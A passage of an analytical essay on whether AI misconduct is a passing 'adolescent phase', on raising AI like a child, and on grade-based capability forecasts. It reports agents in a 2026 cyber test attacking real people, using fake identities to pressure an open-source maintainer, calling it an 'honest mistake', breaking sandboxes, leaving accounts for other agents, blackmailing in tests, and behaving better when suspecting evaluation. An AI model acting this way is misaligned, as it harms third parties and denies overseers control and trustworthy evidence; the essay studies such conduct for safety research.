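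These improvements are good evidence that hallucination can be reduced. They don't justify waiting for it to go away on its own, because GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate rose again only two months after GPT-6 Astra's large fall. A forecaster would do better to ask whether developers know what causes a failure and whether they have a strong reason to fix it. They had a strong reason to fix the hands in AI-generated images, because anyone could see a sixth finger. They have less reason to fix made-up birthdays, which look just like real ones and aren't penalized on most tests.

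## Misconduct by AI agents and the idea of an adolescent phase

A chatbot that makes up a birthday misleads the person who asked for it. An AI agent can also send messages, change files and run programs, so its misbehavior can harm people who have never used it. If we expect agents to outgrow this and give them more freedom in the meantime, we risk more serious harm than a wrong answer. People often describe such agents as teenagers, and the best-known work on AI and adolescence is an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

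### Who the adolescent is

In Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), the adolescent is humanity. The essay opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei thinks humanity has now reached that point. AI is about to give it enormous power, and he finds it unclear whether its social and political systems have "the maturity to wield it". The AI he worries about is nothing like a teenager, since he imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

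He uses the image as a warning, though he thinks the odds are good if people act carefully. Elsewhere in the essay he comes close to saying that AI outgrows gaps in its abilities. He writes that developers fix nearly every weakness users notice, often within months, and gives the example of malformed hands in early AI-generated images. He makes no such claim about misconduct. He expects training to go wrong in ways that developers may notice only when it is too late, and his remedies, such as better training, monitoring and laws, all require people to act.

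Much of the coverage repeated the warning. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) led with the danger of "civilization-level damage", and UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* pictured humanity as a teenager with the keys to a supercar. Two other writers also urged caution, but described the AI as the adolescent. *Part I: When Power Grows Faster Than Wisdom*, a column on Techstrong.ai, compares it to a boy in *The Twilight Zone* who can change reality and terrorises his town. A blog post from the cloud company Mission Cloud calls agents "belligerent teenagers" that lack judgement but mean no harm. One such agent had overwritten an entire live system when its user asked for a single change.

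The reassuring version of the adolescence comparison came from a social media post unrelated to Amodei's essay. Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were posting dramatic statements about existence. Mario Nawfal, who has a very large following on X, wrote that one of them was having its "edgy teen manifesto phase" and that nobody needed to worry. The AI Times called this a reasonable view that might be completely wrong. Dramatic posts are harmless, but an agent with access to a company's computers could do damage.

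### What the reassurance assumes

Teenage misconduct, such as shoplifting, is usually a phase. In many countries, offending rises through the early teens, peaks in the late teens and falls during the twenties. The psychologist Terrie Moffitt argued in 1993 that most teenagers who break the law stop as they take on adult roles, and that only a small group continues.

But waiting for a phase to end is sensible only if the harm in the meantime is small, as it usually is with young children. A toddler who hits her brother can't hurt him much, and by the time she could, she has normally learned not to. An adult is also likely to be in the room. So the reassurance depends on strength and judgement growing at about the same pace, on weakness limiting the damage until then, and on someone being there to step in.

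Even in people, strength and judgement grow together only roughly. In 2019 Grace Icenogle, Laurence Steinberg and colleagues published tests of more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Average performance on tasks such as memory and reasoning reached adult levels at about 16, while self-restraint and resistance to pressure from friends kept improving after 18. The assumption that strength and judgement grow together is weakest in adolescence, so comparing AI to an adolescent works as a warning, as in Amodei's essay, but is an odd way to reassure people.

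### The July 2026 test incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well agents could attack computer networks. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), in ten of those runs an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

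Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that deception was a by-product of its persistence with a difficult task. The institute had also made misconduct easier by deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. In some runs, the institute's instructions also gave the false impression that no permitted solution existed, but some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

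Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) found unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run in a simulation from just before the attack. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on, adding as many as 16 pieces of information that pointed to a real maintainer with no connection to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually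 answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. After all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays.

A model that answers questions about good conduct correctly but misbehaves during tasks closely resembles a teenager who can recite the rules but breaks them. The teenager's self-control will probably improve as her brain matures. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training in good conduct may have carried over well to direct questions but badly to long, difficult tasks, although they had too little information about the training to check. If so, the gap between the model's answers and its behaviour will close only when somebody changes the training.

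### Strength without judgement

Developers make a model better at hacking by training it on problems like those in the exercise. Its conduct depends largely on other training, and progress in one doesn't guarantee progress in the other. *Section 4a: Alignment Assessment*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety document for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company calling that model its "best-aligned" so far, meaning it behaved as intended most reliably. Anthropic also thought it probably carried the greatest risk from misbehaviour of any model the company had released. The model misbehaved less often than its predecessors but could do more damage when it did.

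Amodei describes another way in which ability and restraint go together in people. Someone who could make a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and so is unlikely to want to make one. He is writing about people who might misuse AI, but the point also applies to agents. A person takes years to become an expert, during which teachers and colleagues get to know her and can turn her away, whereas a model acquires the skill without that scrutiny.

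### When weakness is the only restraint

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each with a cybersecurity task and an opportunity to attack an uninvolved third party. They counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to the third party, and read the models' reasoning in the other runs to see why they had not tried.

| Developer | Model, oldest first | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
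| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
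| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have a perfect record here, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be impractical, so it is like a toddler who hasn't opened the medicine cupboard because she can't reach it. A more capable model with the same attitude would be dangerous. The last column is only a rough indication, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably show why it acted, and some of the reasoning was hard to classify.

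The amount of harm one teenager can do in an evening is also limited, whereas Amodei expects powerful AI to run in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. At Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3%, a million runs of these scenarios would include about 3,000 attempted attacks. The researchers designed the scenarios to tempt models, so the rate in ordinary work should be far lower, but it still has to be multiplied by the number of copies.

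The copies also share their faults. In a group of thirty teenagers, someone will probably refuse to join in or tell a parent, whereas thirty copies of a model have the same parameters. Amodei adds that different companies train their models in similar ways, so their safeguards may fail together. Agents can also build on one another's misconduct. In the July incident, one agent left accounts and instructions for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them.

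### Whether anyone is watching

On 28 July, about three days after the unauthorised actions began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and contained the incident within roughly an hour. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the runs. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this with similar incidents at other organisations and said, "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored." AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable, much as parents might leave medicine on a shelf that their growing child can now reach.

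Supervision of AI agents can work, but someone has to build it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four earlier incidents in which its models attacked real systems during tests, after a set-up error left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to accept the claim.

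An adult who catches a child misbehaving can also teach her something. When a reviewer in the July incident objected to the code, the agent called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried again (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Even if the agent had stopped and apologised, the next copy would have started the task with no memory of the reviewer's objection. The model could learn from the incident only if its developer trained it again.

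### How conduct changed between versions

Anthropic's later models have done much better. One test put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain an agent. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026).

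Someone who believes in an adolescent phase could point to Anthropic's models, whose attack rate in AISI's scenarios went from 8% to 60% and then down to almost nothing, much as offending rises and falls with age in people. The rate for OpenAI's models, however, rose from 0% to 7% to 32%. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra, which AISI tested before its public release, attacked more often than the two earlier models. The idea of an adolescent phase can fit both patterns if we say that Claude has outgrown the phase and GPT is still in it, but then it fits any sequence of results and can't tell us what the next model will do.

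The idea of an adolescent phase would have misled a forecaster who relied on it earlier in the year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* relays Anthropic's statement that nearly all of Mythos Preview's severe incidents involved earlier internal versions and that the final version was "greatly improved". Mythos 5, a later model with a similar name, then had the worst record of the eight models that AISI tested.

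The other explanation is that Anthropic changed specific things. The company looked for the cause of what it calls biased reasoning, the habit of reading evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. It found no single cause, but adding more training exercises in good conduct reduced the habit on a test it had kept out of training. This is the best evidence for the explanation, although it concerns only part of the misconduct and Anthropic was assessing its own work.

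The size of the improvement depends on the test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked in AISI's 100 scenarios. In Anthropic's recreation of an earlier incident, however, they did something severely harmful about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 all frequently continued the attack in AISI's replays of the July incident, even though GPT-5.5 never attacked in the scenarios.

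### Suspicion of being tested

Good results are also harder to interpret when a model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a test of its conduct. The model may behave better because it suspects a test, as teenagers do when they think their parents are watching. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of scenarios from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), but Anthropic's later models did so much more often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that newer models behaved well because they recognised the test.

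A different suspicion may make a model look worse than it is. A model that concludes nothing around it is real may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack in reality, while the low rates for the newer Claude models may understate how often they would.

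Suppose a model suspects in 96 of 100 runs that its conduct is being tested. It behaves perfectly in all 96 and misbehaves in three of the other four. It misbehaves in 3% of all runs, but in 75% of those where it doesn't suspect a test. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but they show why a misconduct rate of about 3% can't settle the matter by itself.

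Researchers could look separately at the runs in which a model never mentions a test, but those runs may differ in other ways, and a model doesn't always write down what affects its behaviour. It would be better to remove the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it treated the situation as real, and it behaved worse. They could do the same to Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. If the newer model still behaved much better, the improvement would be real. Records of how often each version misbehaves in ordinary use would also help, as long as the versions were doing similar work.

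That would still leave the question of whether models behave better because they are more advanced or because developers train them to. A developer could test this by training two versions of a model to the same level of ability and giving only one of them additional training in good conduct. If both behaved better than the previous model, that would support the claim that models outgrow misconduct. If only the version with the additional training did, the next model's conduct would depend on whether its developer repeated that training.

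Testing models with a new kind of temptation would also be informative, because a person who has really matured behaves better in situations nobody prepared her for. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its conduct as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of AISI's scenarios and Opus 4.8 in only 8%. Anthropic's tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such exercises, so a good result on one no longer shows how a model would behave in a situation its developers hadn't thought of.

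## Proposals to raise an AI system like a child

Some people think developers should bring up an AI system the way parents bring up a child. The columnist in the Manila Bulletin summed up Turing's idea of a child machine as "Don't build a genius; raise one". Nobody has managed to write down good values completely, yet most children grow into decent adults because the people around them care for them, set an example and correct them. An AI agent that can recite the rules and still break them, as Claude Mythos 5 did in July 2026, probably also needs something other than more rules. The proposal is a method claim, like the claim that models learn skills best from easy lessons, but it concerns values.

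### A constitution in place of a rulebook

Anthropic has come closest to putting the idea into practice. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training, describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. The company generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because rules can't cover every situation and can do harm when followed rigidly.

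Askell and colleagues also worry that training a model on a narrow rule may teach it a broader lesson that nobody intended. Suppose developers train a model always to recommend professional help when a user talks about feelings, even when this won't help the user. The model may learn to put protecting itself ahead of other people's needs in general. Askell and colleagues therefore try to explain the rules they want Claude to follow. They keep a few absolute prohibitions, and for now they rank human oversight above the model's own ethical judgement, in case training has given it bad values without anyone noticing.

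In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic makes some promises that resemble what a parent might promise a growing child, such as giving it more autonomy as trust increases. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and one of the constitution's two lead authors, makes the comparison openly. When Anthropic published the constitution, she told *TIME* to imagine discovering that your six-year-old is a genius. She said you would have to be honest with the child, who would see through anything else. On the podcast *Offline with Jon Favreau*, Askell also asked what happens when the child you have taught to be good is 15 and smarter than you.

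Rewards and punishments work only while the parent can tell what the child has done. A parent who can no longer check has to hope that the child has accepted the reasons for behaving well. A developer will be in the same position with a model that is better at hiding mistakes than its testers are at finding them.

Askell and colleagues are more cautious about the comparison in Claude's constitution. They see "analogies to parents raising a child" but call Anthropic's situation "quite different", because the company has much more influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and a commercial interest in how Claude turns out. Claude also has no childhood in the ordinary sense, since nobody lives with it for years and its moral education consists of documents, examples and rewards.

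### Hinton's mothers and babies

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, compares AI to the parent and people to the child. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that people won't be able to keep machines subservient once the machines are more intelligent (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*). He proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" instead (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother.

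A baby's control over its mother is limited, however. She gets up at night when it cries, but she takes scissors away from it even if it objects loudly. An AI that cared for people in this way might overrule them for their own good. Anthropic's emphasis on human oversight is meant to prevent this, among other things.

Hinton's proposal also doesn't involve raising the AI. A mother's attachment to her baby depends partly on evolved drives, and he wants developers to build an equivalent into AI, though he has said he doesn't know how. The best-known objection to raising an AI like a child is that the AI would lack such drives.

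### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than twenty years, made this objection in his 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*. The name comes from a television story. A spaceship captain explores a captured alien ship that can pass through asteroids, finds the lever that switches this ability on, and takes the lever back to his own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery it controlled.

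Yudkowsky argues that kind but firm parenting is also a lever:

1. People notice what varies. Some children have kind parents and others don't, so we credit the parents with the result. Every child has a human brain, so we forget that the brain is necessary too.
2. An animal that grows thick fur when it gets cold needs more machinery than one that always has thick fur, because it also needs a way to detect the cold and connect it to the growth of fur. The cold sets off the response but doesn't contain the instructions for it.
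3. Children's responses to their upbringing depend on such machinery, and they do more than copy. Children who grow up among adults speaking an improvised mixture of languages, for example, turn it into a full language with its own grammar. People also tend to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred, probably because this helped their ancestors to live in groups.
4. An AI has none of this machinery unless its designers provide it. Designing an AI that becomes kind if people treat it kindly would be harder than designing one that is kind in any case.

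He concludes that a machine built only to make as many paperclips as possible would still have that goal after being raised by loving parents.

Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, similarly argues in *Why Not Just: Raise AI Like Kids?* that evolution prepared children's brains to learn values from the people around them, and that we can't assume the same of an AI. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points to people who have raised a wolf or a chimpanzee from birth as one of the family. The animal got plenty of affection and clear limits, but these stories often end with someone badly injured.

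Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* outlines the theory of the brain on which Byrnes bases his view. He divides it into a learning subsystem, which starts out knowing little, and a steering subsystem, whose innate drives determine what the person finds rewarding or unpleasant. Some of these drives are social, such as a wish for other people's admiration. His proposal for a future AI that works like a brain is roughly:

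innate social drives + suitable experience = good values

Byrnes thinks that if researchers could work out how human social drives function and build them into an AI, raising it in a loving family would probably be enough, though this might be impractically slow for a machine that thinks much faster than its parents. He and Hinton therefore want similar things, and neither expects upbringing alone to work.

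The objection meets Hesse's standard for testing an analogy because it identifies a difference in what makes upbringing work. Yudkowsky's third step also has some independent support. Some developmental psychologists argue that infants recognise caregiving as a special kind of relationship before they can talk, so they may not have to learn from scratch what kindness means.

### How much parents shape adults

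Byrnes also questions how much upbringing determines what people are like as adults. His essay *Heritability* (2025) reviews twin studies, which divide the differences between people into shares due to genes (A), growing up in the same home (C), and everything else, including luck and measurement error (E).

Identical twins have the same genes and the same home, while fraternal twins have the same home but share only about half of the genes that vary between people. If the effects simply add up, the correlations between twins are:

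identical twins: r₁ = A + C

fraternal twins: r₂ = ½A + C

Subtracting one equation from the other gives A = 2 × (r₁ − r₂), and C is then 2r₂ − r₁. If identical twins' scores on a personality test have a correlation of 0.50 and fraternal twins' scores a correlation of 0.25, genes account for half of the differences between people and the shared home for none. According to Byrnes, studies of adults in rich countries usually give similar results. Adoption studies also tend to find that the adoptive home has little lasting effect on personality.

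The genetic share is disputed. Scott Alexander's *Missing Heritability* gives a typical twin-study estimate of about 60% for adult intelligence, and Byrnes notes that another way of measuring heritability can give 5% or less for some traits. He also warns that the calculation above underestimates the share due to the home when genes affect one another.

Even if the low figure for the home is right, it doesn't mean that children would turn out the same without parents. Most of these studies leave out families in severe poverty, and they can detect only the effects of differences between homes. If every family in a country teaches that stealing is wrong, the lesson may matter a great deal and still add nothing to C, the estimate for shared environment. Parents may also treat two siblings differently, and the effect of that is counted in E, the estimate for environment that siblings don't share.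 Studies that compare identical twins with each other suggest that harsh parenting does make children more antisocial, though the effect may not last into adulthood.

Inborn machinery can escape notice in the same way. Byrnes points out that genes give people two arms, yet the number of arms has low heritability because the few differences between people come mostly from accidents. If nearly every child is born able to respond to kindness, a twin study won't show how much upbringing depends on that ability.

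Twin studies weaken the idea that good parents can reliably produce good adults, which is an assumption behind the upbringing proposal. But they are a poor guide to how much a developer can achieve, because a developer can adjust a model directly or start again with a fresh copy, and a parent can do neither with a child's brain.

### How much of the lever is attached

When Yudkowsky wrote his essay, it was natural to imagine programming each of an AI's responses line by line. Language models instead pick up ways of reasoning and making choices from human writing, as Anthropic explains in an account of its work on the "moral formation" of AI. Novels, letters and advice columns are full of people responding to kindness and blame. A model that predicts such text well must have captured some of these patterns. It may therefore have acquired at least part of what makes people respond to such treatment,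 and an appeal to fairness may affect its behaviour although nobody programmed it to.

Human writing also contains bad examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to act unethically. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that the model treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does.

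Yudkowsky has since restated his objection with language models in mind. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, argues that such models can imitate human traits but don't acquire them by doing so, just as an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't get drunk.

An AI that imitated a kind person in every situation would do what its developers wanted, whatever went on inside it. But the imitation may break down in an unfamiliar situation or when later training rewards something else. In January 2026, Sigal Samuel of Vox asked Askell how sure she was that the constitution shapes Claude's real values, and not just the values it pretends to have. Askell replied, "I want more and better science around this."

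### Teaching reasons

In Anthropic's experiment, the most detailed so far, Kutasov and colleagues tested which kind of moral training carries over to new situations. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to temptations to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without extra training, it did so 22% of the time on average. They then trained copies of the model on different sets of written examples and tested them again.

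| Extra training | How often the model misbehaved |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its values | 3% |
| More of the same (about 85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face a moral dilemma (3 million tokens) | 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final revision to fit the constitution | 19% |

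Thousands of examples of good behaviour had little effect on their own, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples that included the reasons for the behaviour worked much better. In the advice conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it with them, but training on these conversations still improved the model's behaviour when it faced a dilemma itself, using a small fraction of the text. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader set of conduct tests.

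In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results support the method claim's point about explanation. Psychologists have long found that children tend to internalize moral rules more when their parents explain how the children's actions affect others than when their parents simply use their power. The cause may be different in a model, though. Kutasov and colleagues think reasons give it a fuller picture of the character it is supposed to have. The training was also nothing like a childhood, since Claude itself wrote and revised the examples of good advice.

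This evidence is limited because Anthropic was testing its own methods, on an older model and in invented situations. The examples with reasons may also have been better in other ways. Anthropic has used these methods in its later models, but they didn't keep Mythos 5 from the July attacks. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of misconduct in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

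Another result suggests that it helps to tell a model what it is like. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recommends descriptions such as "I am risk-averse" over rules of the form "Whenever X, I do Y". Similarly, in a 2014 experiment, three- to six-year-olds helped more when an adult had talked to them about being a helper than when she had talked about helping. But later researchers found that children who had thought of themselves as helpers became less willing to try again after failing at a task. The method is unreliable with models for other reasons. One of Google's Gemma models improved only after more than about 2 million tokens of this training, and Alibaba's Qwen responded less well.

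*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing Yudkowsky's claim that the effect of a lesson depends on what is already in the learner. The researchers trained models on documents about different sets of values, then gave them all identical examples of how to behave. The models drew different values from the same examples, depending on the documents. Yudkowsky was therefore right, but the researchers put the necessary background into the models with more text, without having to write it in code.

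### When later training rewards the opposite

People with a good upbringing sometimes take jobs that reward cheating. Similarly, developers can teach a model good conduct and then mistakenly reward it for cheating on programming tasks.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught an openly available OpenAI model a short constitution and then deliberately rewarded it for breaking some of the rules. Some effects of the earlier training lasted, but the model still learned to misbehave, although more slowly in one experiment. It also became more likely than a model without the constitution to argue that its rules didn't apply to the case at hand.

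Khursheed and colleagues compared constitutions that gave different reasons for the same rules, and the reasons made little difference. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results, but the reasons were unusual. One constitution justified its rules by America's interests, and another said only that the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them. Neither explained what is wrong with hurting people, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether moral reasons would have worked better. The model was also much smaller than Claude.

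Anthropic's finding that good conduct survived reinforcement learning doesn't contradict this either, because that training didn't reward misconduct. Byrnes makes a related point about any AI that keeps learning after its release. In the long run, it may settle into whatever behaviour the world rewards, because developers can choose its childhood but can't control the world it enters.

### No child to raise

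Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who studies how children learn, has a different objection. In a 2025 article in *Science*, she, Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what many others know. If she is right, it makes no more sense to raise a language model like a child than to raise a library like one. The same view led to her experiments on choosing a substitute tool.

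The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) presents Gopnik's case through three stories, about a golem (a clay figure that comes to life in Jewish legend), a pot of stone soup and a digital child. In the traditional soup story, travellers promise to make soup from just a stone, then persuade the villagers to add carrots, onions and meat. The villagers are amazed at the stone, although they supplied the other ingredients themselves. Gopnik has told a version in which technology executives promise to make intelligence from a few algorithms, but first ask the public for its writing and pictures, then ask people to rate the answers.

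She also rejects the idea that intelligence is a single thing that a machine can have more or less of. In an interview quoted in Belshaw's *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence*, she describes it as many abilities, some of which come at the expense of others. For example, a small child is good at exploring but bad at getting things done. So a model that becomes more capable isn't developing from a child into an adult.

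Gopnik's view explains why adding documents and stories can change a model's behaviour so much. It fits today's agents less well because, unlike a library, they can invent false identities to achieve their goals. A system that can do this needs some restraint whether or not it counts as a child. The models behind recent advances in mathematics have also done more than pass on what people already knew. But her objection concerns current models, and someone might still build a machine that explores the world for itself as a child does.

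### What each view predicts

None of these writers has set out predictions for experiments like the ones above, but each view suggests some.

| View | When the model meets a new temptation | When later training rewards misconduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model can acquire good values from explanation and example (Askell) | It usually behaves well, especially if it has learned the reasons | It resists, at least for a while |
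| Upbringing fails without the right machinery (Yudkowsky) | It may behave well in familiar cases and badly in strange ones | It gives way, because it was only imitating good values |
| A model is a cultural technology (Gopnik) | It depends on which human writing the situation resembles | It changes along with its training material |

Training on advice worked, and the good conduct carried over from talking to acting, which supports Askell's view. The effect of changing the AI's name is easier to explain with Gopnik's view. The July attacks are closer to what Yudkowsky would expect, since the model that carried them out could describe what was wrong with them. He would also be less surprised that Khursheed and colleagues' model learned so easily to break its rules. Gopnik's view is the hardest to refute, because almost any result could reflect something in the training material.

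All of these experiments tested what a model should learn. An upbringing also has an order, with moral education coming early, before the child is strong enough to do much harm. Experiments on critical periods give conflicting hints about whether the same order would help an AI system. Blurred images early in training did lasting damage to a network's vision, but language models soon forgot their first language.

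*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes an experiment that would directly test whether the order of training matters. Researchers would train one copy of a language model to respect social rules, then train it in a sandbox that tends to weaken that respect. They would train another copy in the reverse order. They would then raise the stakes beyond anything in the training and measure how often each copy broke a rule. They would also measure how much sandbox training it took to undo the social training. Nobody has reported running the experiment. If early lessons were no more durable than late ones, developers would have no reason to give a model anything like a childhood, and could put its moral training wherever it worked best, perhaps at the end.

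## Forecasts that rank models by school grade

Some forecasters use school grades to predict what AI will do next. The best-known example is *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He gave three OpenAI models school grades and predicted another jump of the same size by the end of 2027, from a smart high schooler to a system that could do an AI researcher's job.

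| Model | Grade | What impressed people | Calculations used in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Preschooler | A few plausible sentences in a row | 4 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Elementary schooler | Longer stories, corrected grammar, very basic arithmetic | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Smart high schooler | Complicated code, competition mathematics, better exam results than most pupils | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ |

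Aschenbrenner joined these grades to a quantity he called effective compute:

effective compute = computation used in training × efficiency of the training method

A new method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation counts the same as a tenfold increase in computation. He expressed both kinds of growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so that they could be added together.

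| Orders of magnitude gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, with a best guess of about 5 |

Five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000. Aschenbrenner also expected large gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting a model reason at length before answering or use a computer as an office worker does. He thought these gains were about as important as the growth in computation but couldn't put them on the same scale. He calculated that AI was developing about three times as fast as a child, and joked that the reader's "3x-speed-child just graduated high school" and would soon take their job.

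### The argument without the grades

Aschenbrenner admitted that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed". He chose each grade by asking at what age a child would have impressed people with the model's best work. GPT-2 wrote a passable paragraph about the American Civil War, picked as the best of ten attempts. No preschooler could have written it, but many preschoolers can easily count to five, which GPT-2 could barely do. The grade has the same fault as a mental age from a psychological test, because it averages abilities that don't develop together in a model.

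Without any grades, most of the forecast is still there:

1. Effective compute grew between 30,000-fold and 1,000,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
2. Models reliably get better at tests as effective compute grows.
3. Effective compute will probably grow about another 100,000-fold by the end of 2027.
4. Models will therefore improve about as much again, which is enough to do an AI researcher's job.

Aschenbrenner supported the first three steps with estimates from the research group Epoch AI and with test scores, which are good reasons to expect much better models. The last step also requires knowing how far GPT-4 was from being able to do a researcher's job, and nobody had measured that. He relied on school grades instead. Most people feel they know roughly how far a high schooler is from a doctorate, and that distance seems shorter than the one from preschool to high school.

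Test scores can't measure this distance either. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, the best models went from about 5% in 2021 to 50% in 2022 and over 90% by 2024. A model that scores 90% can gain only ten more points, however much better it gets. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability shows how much better one model is than another. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but AI capability has no such unit. So Aschenbrenner could say that effective compute would grow by about as much as before, but he couldn't show that ability would too.

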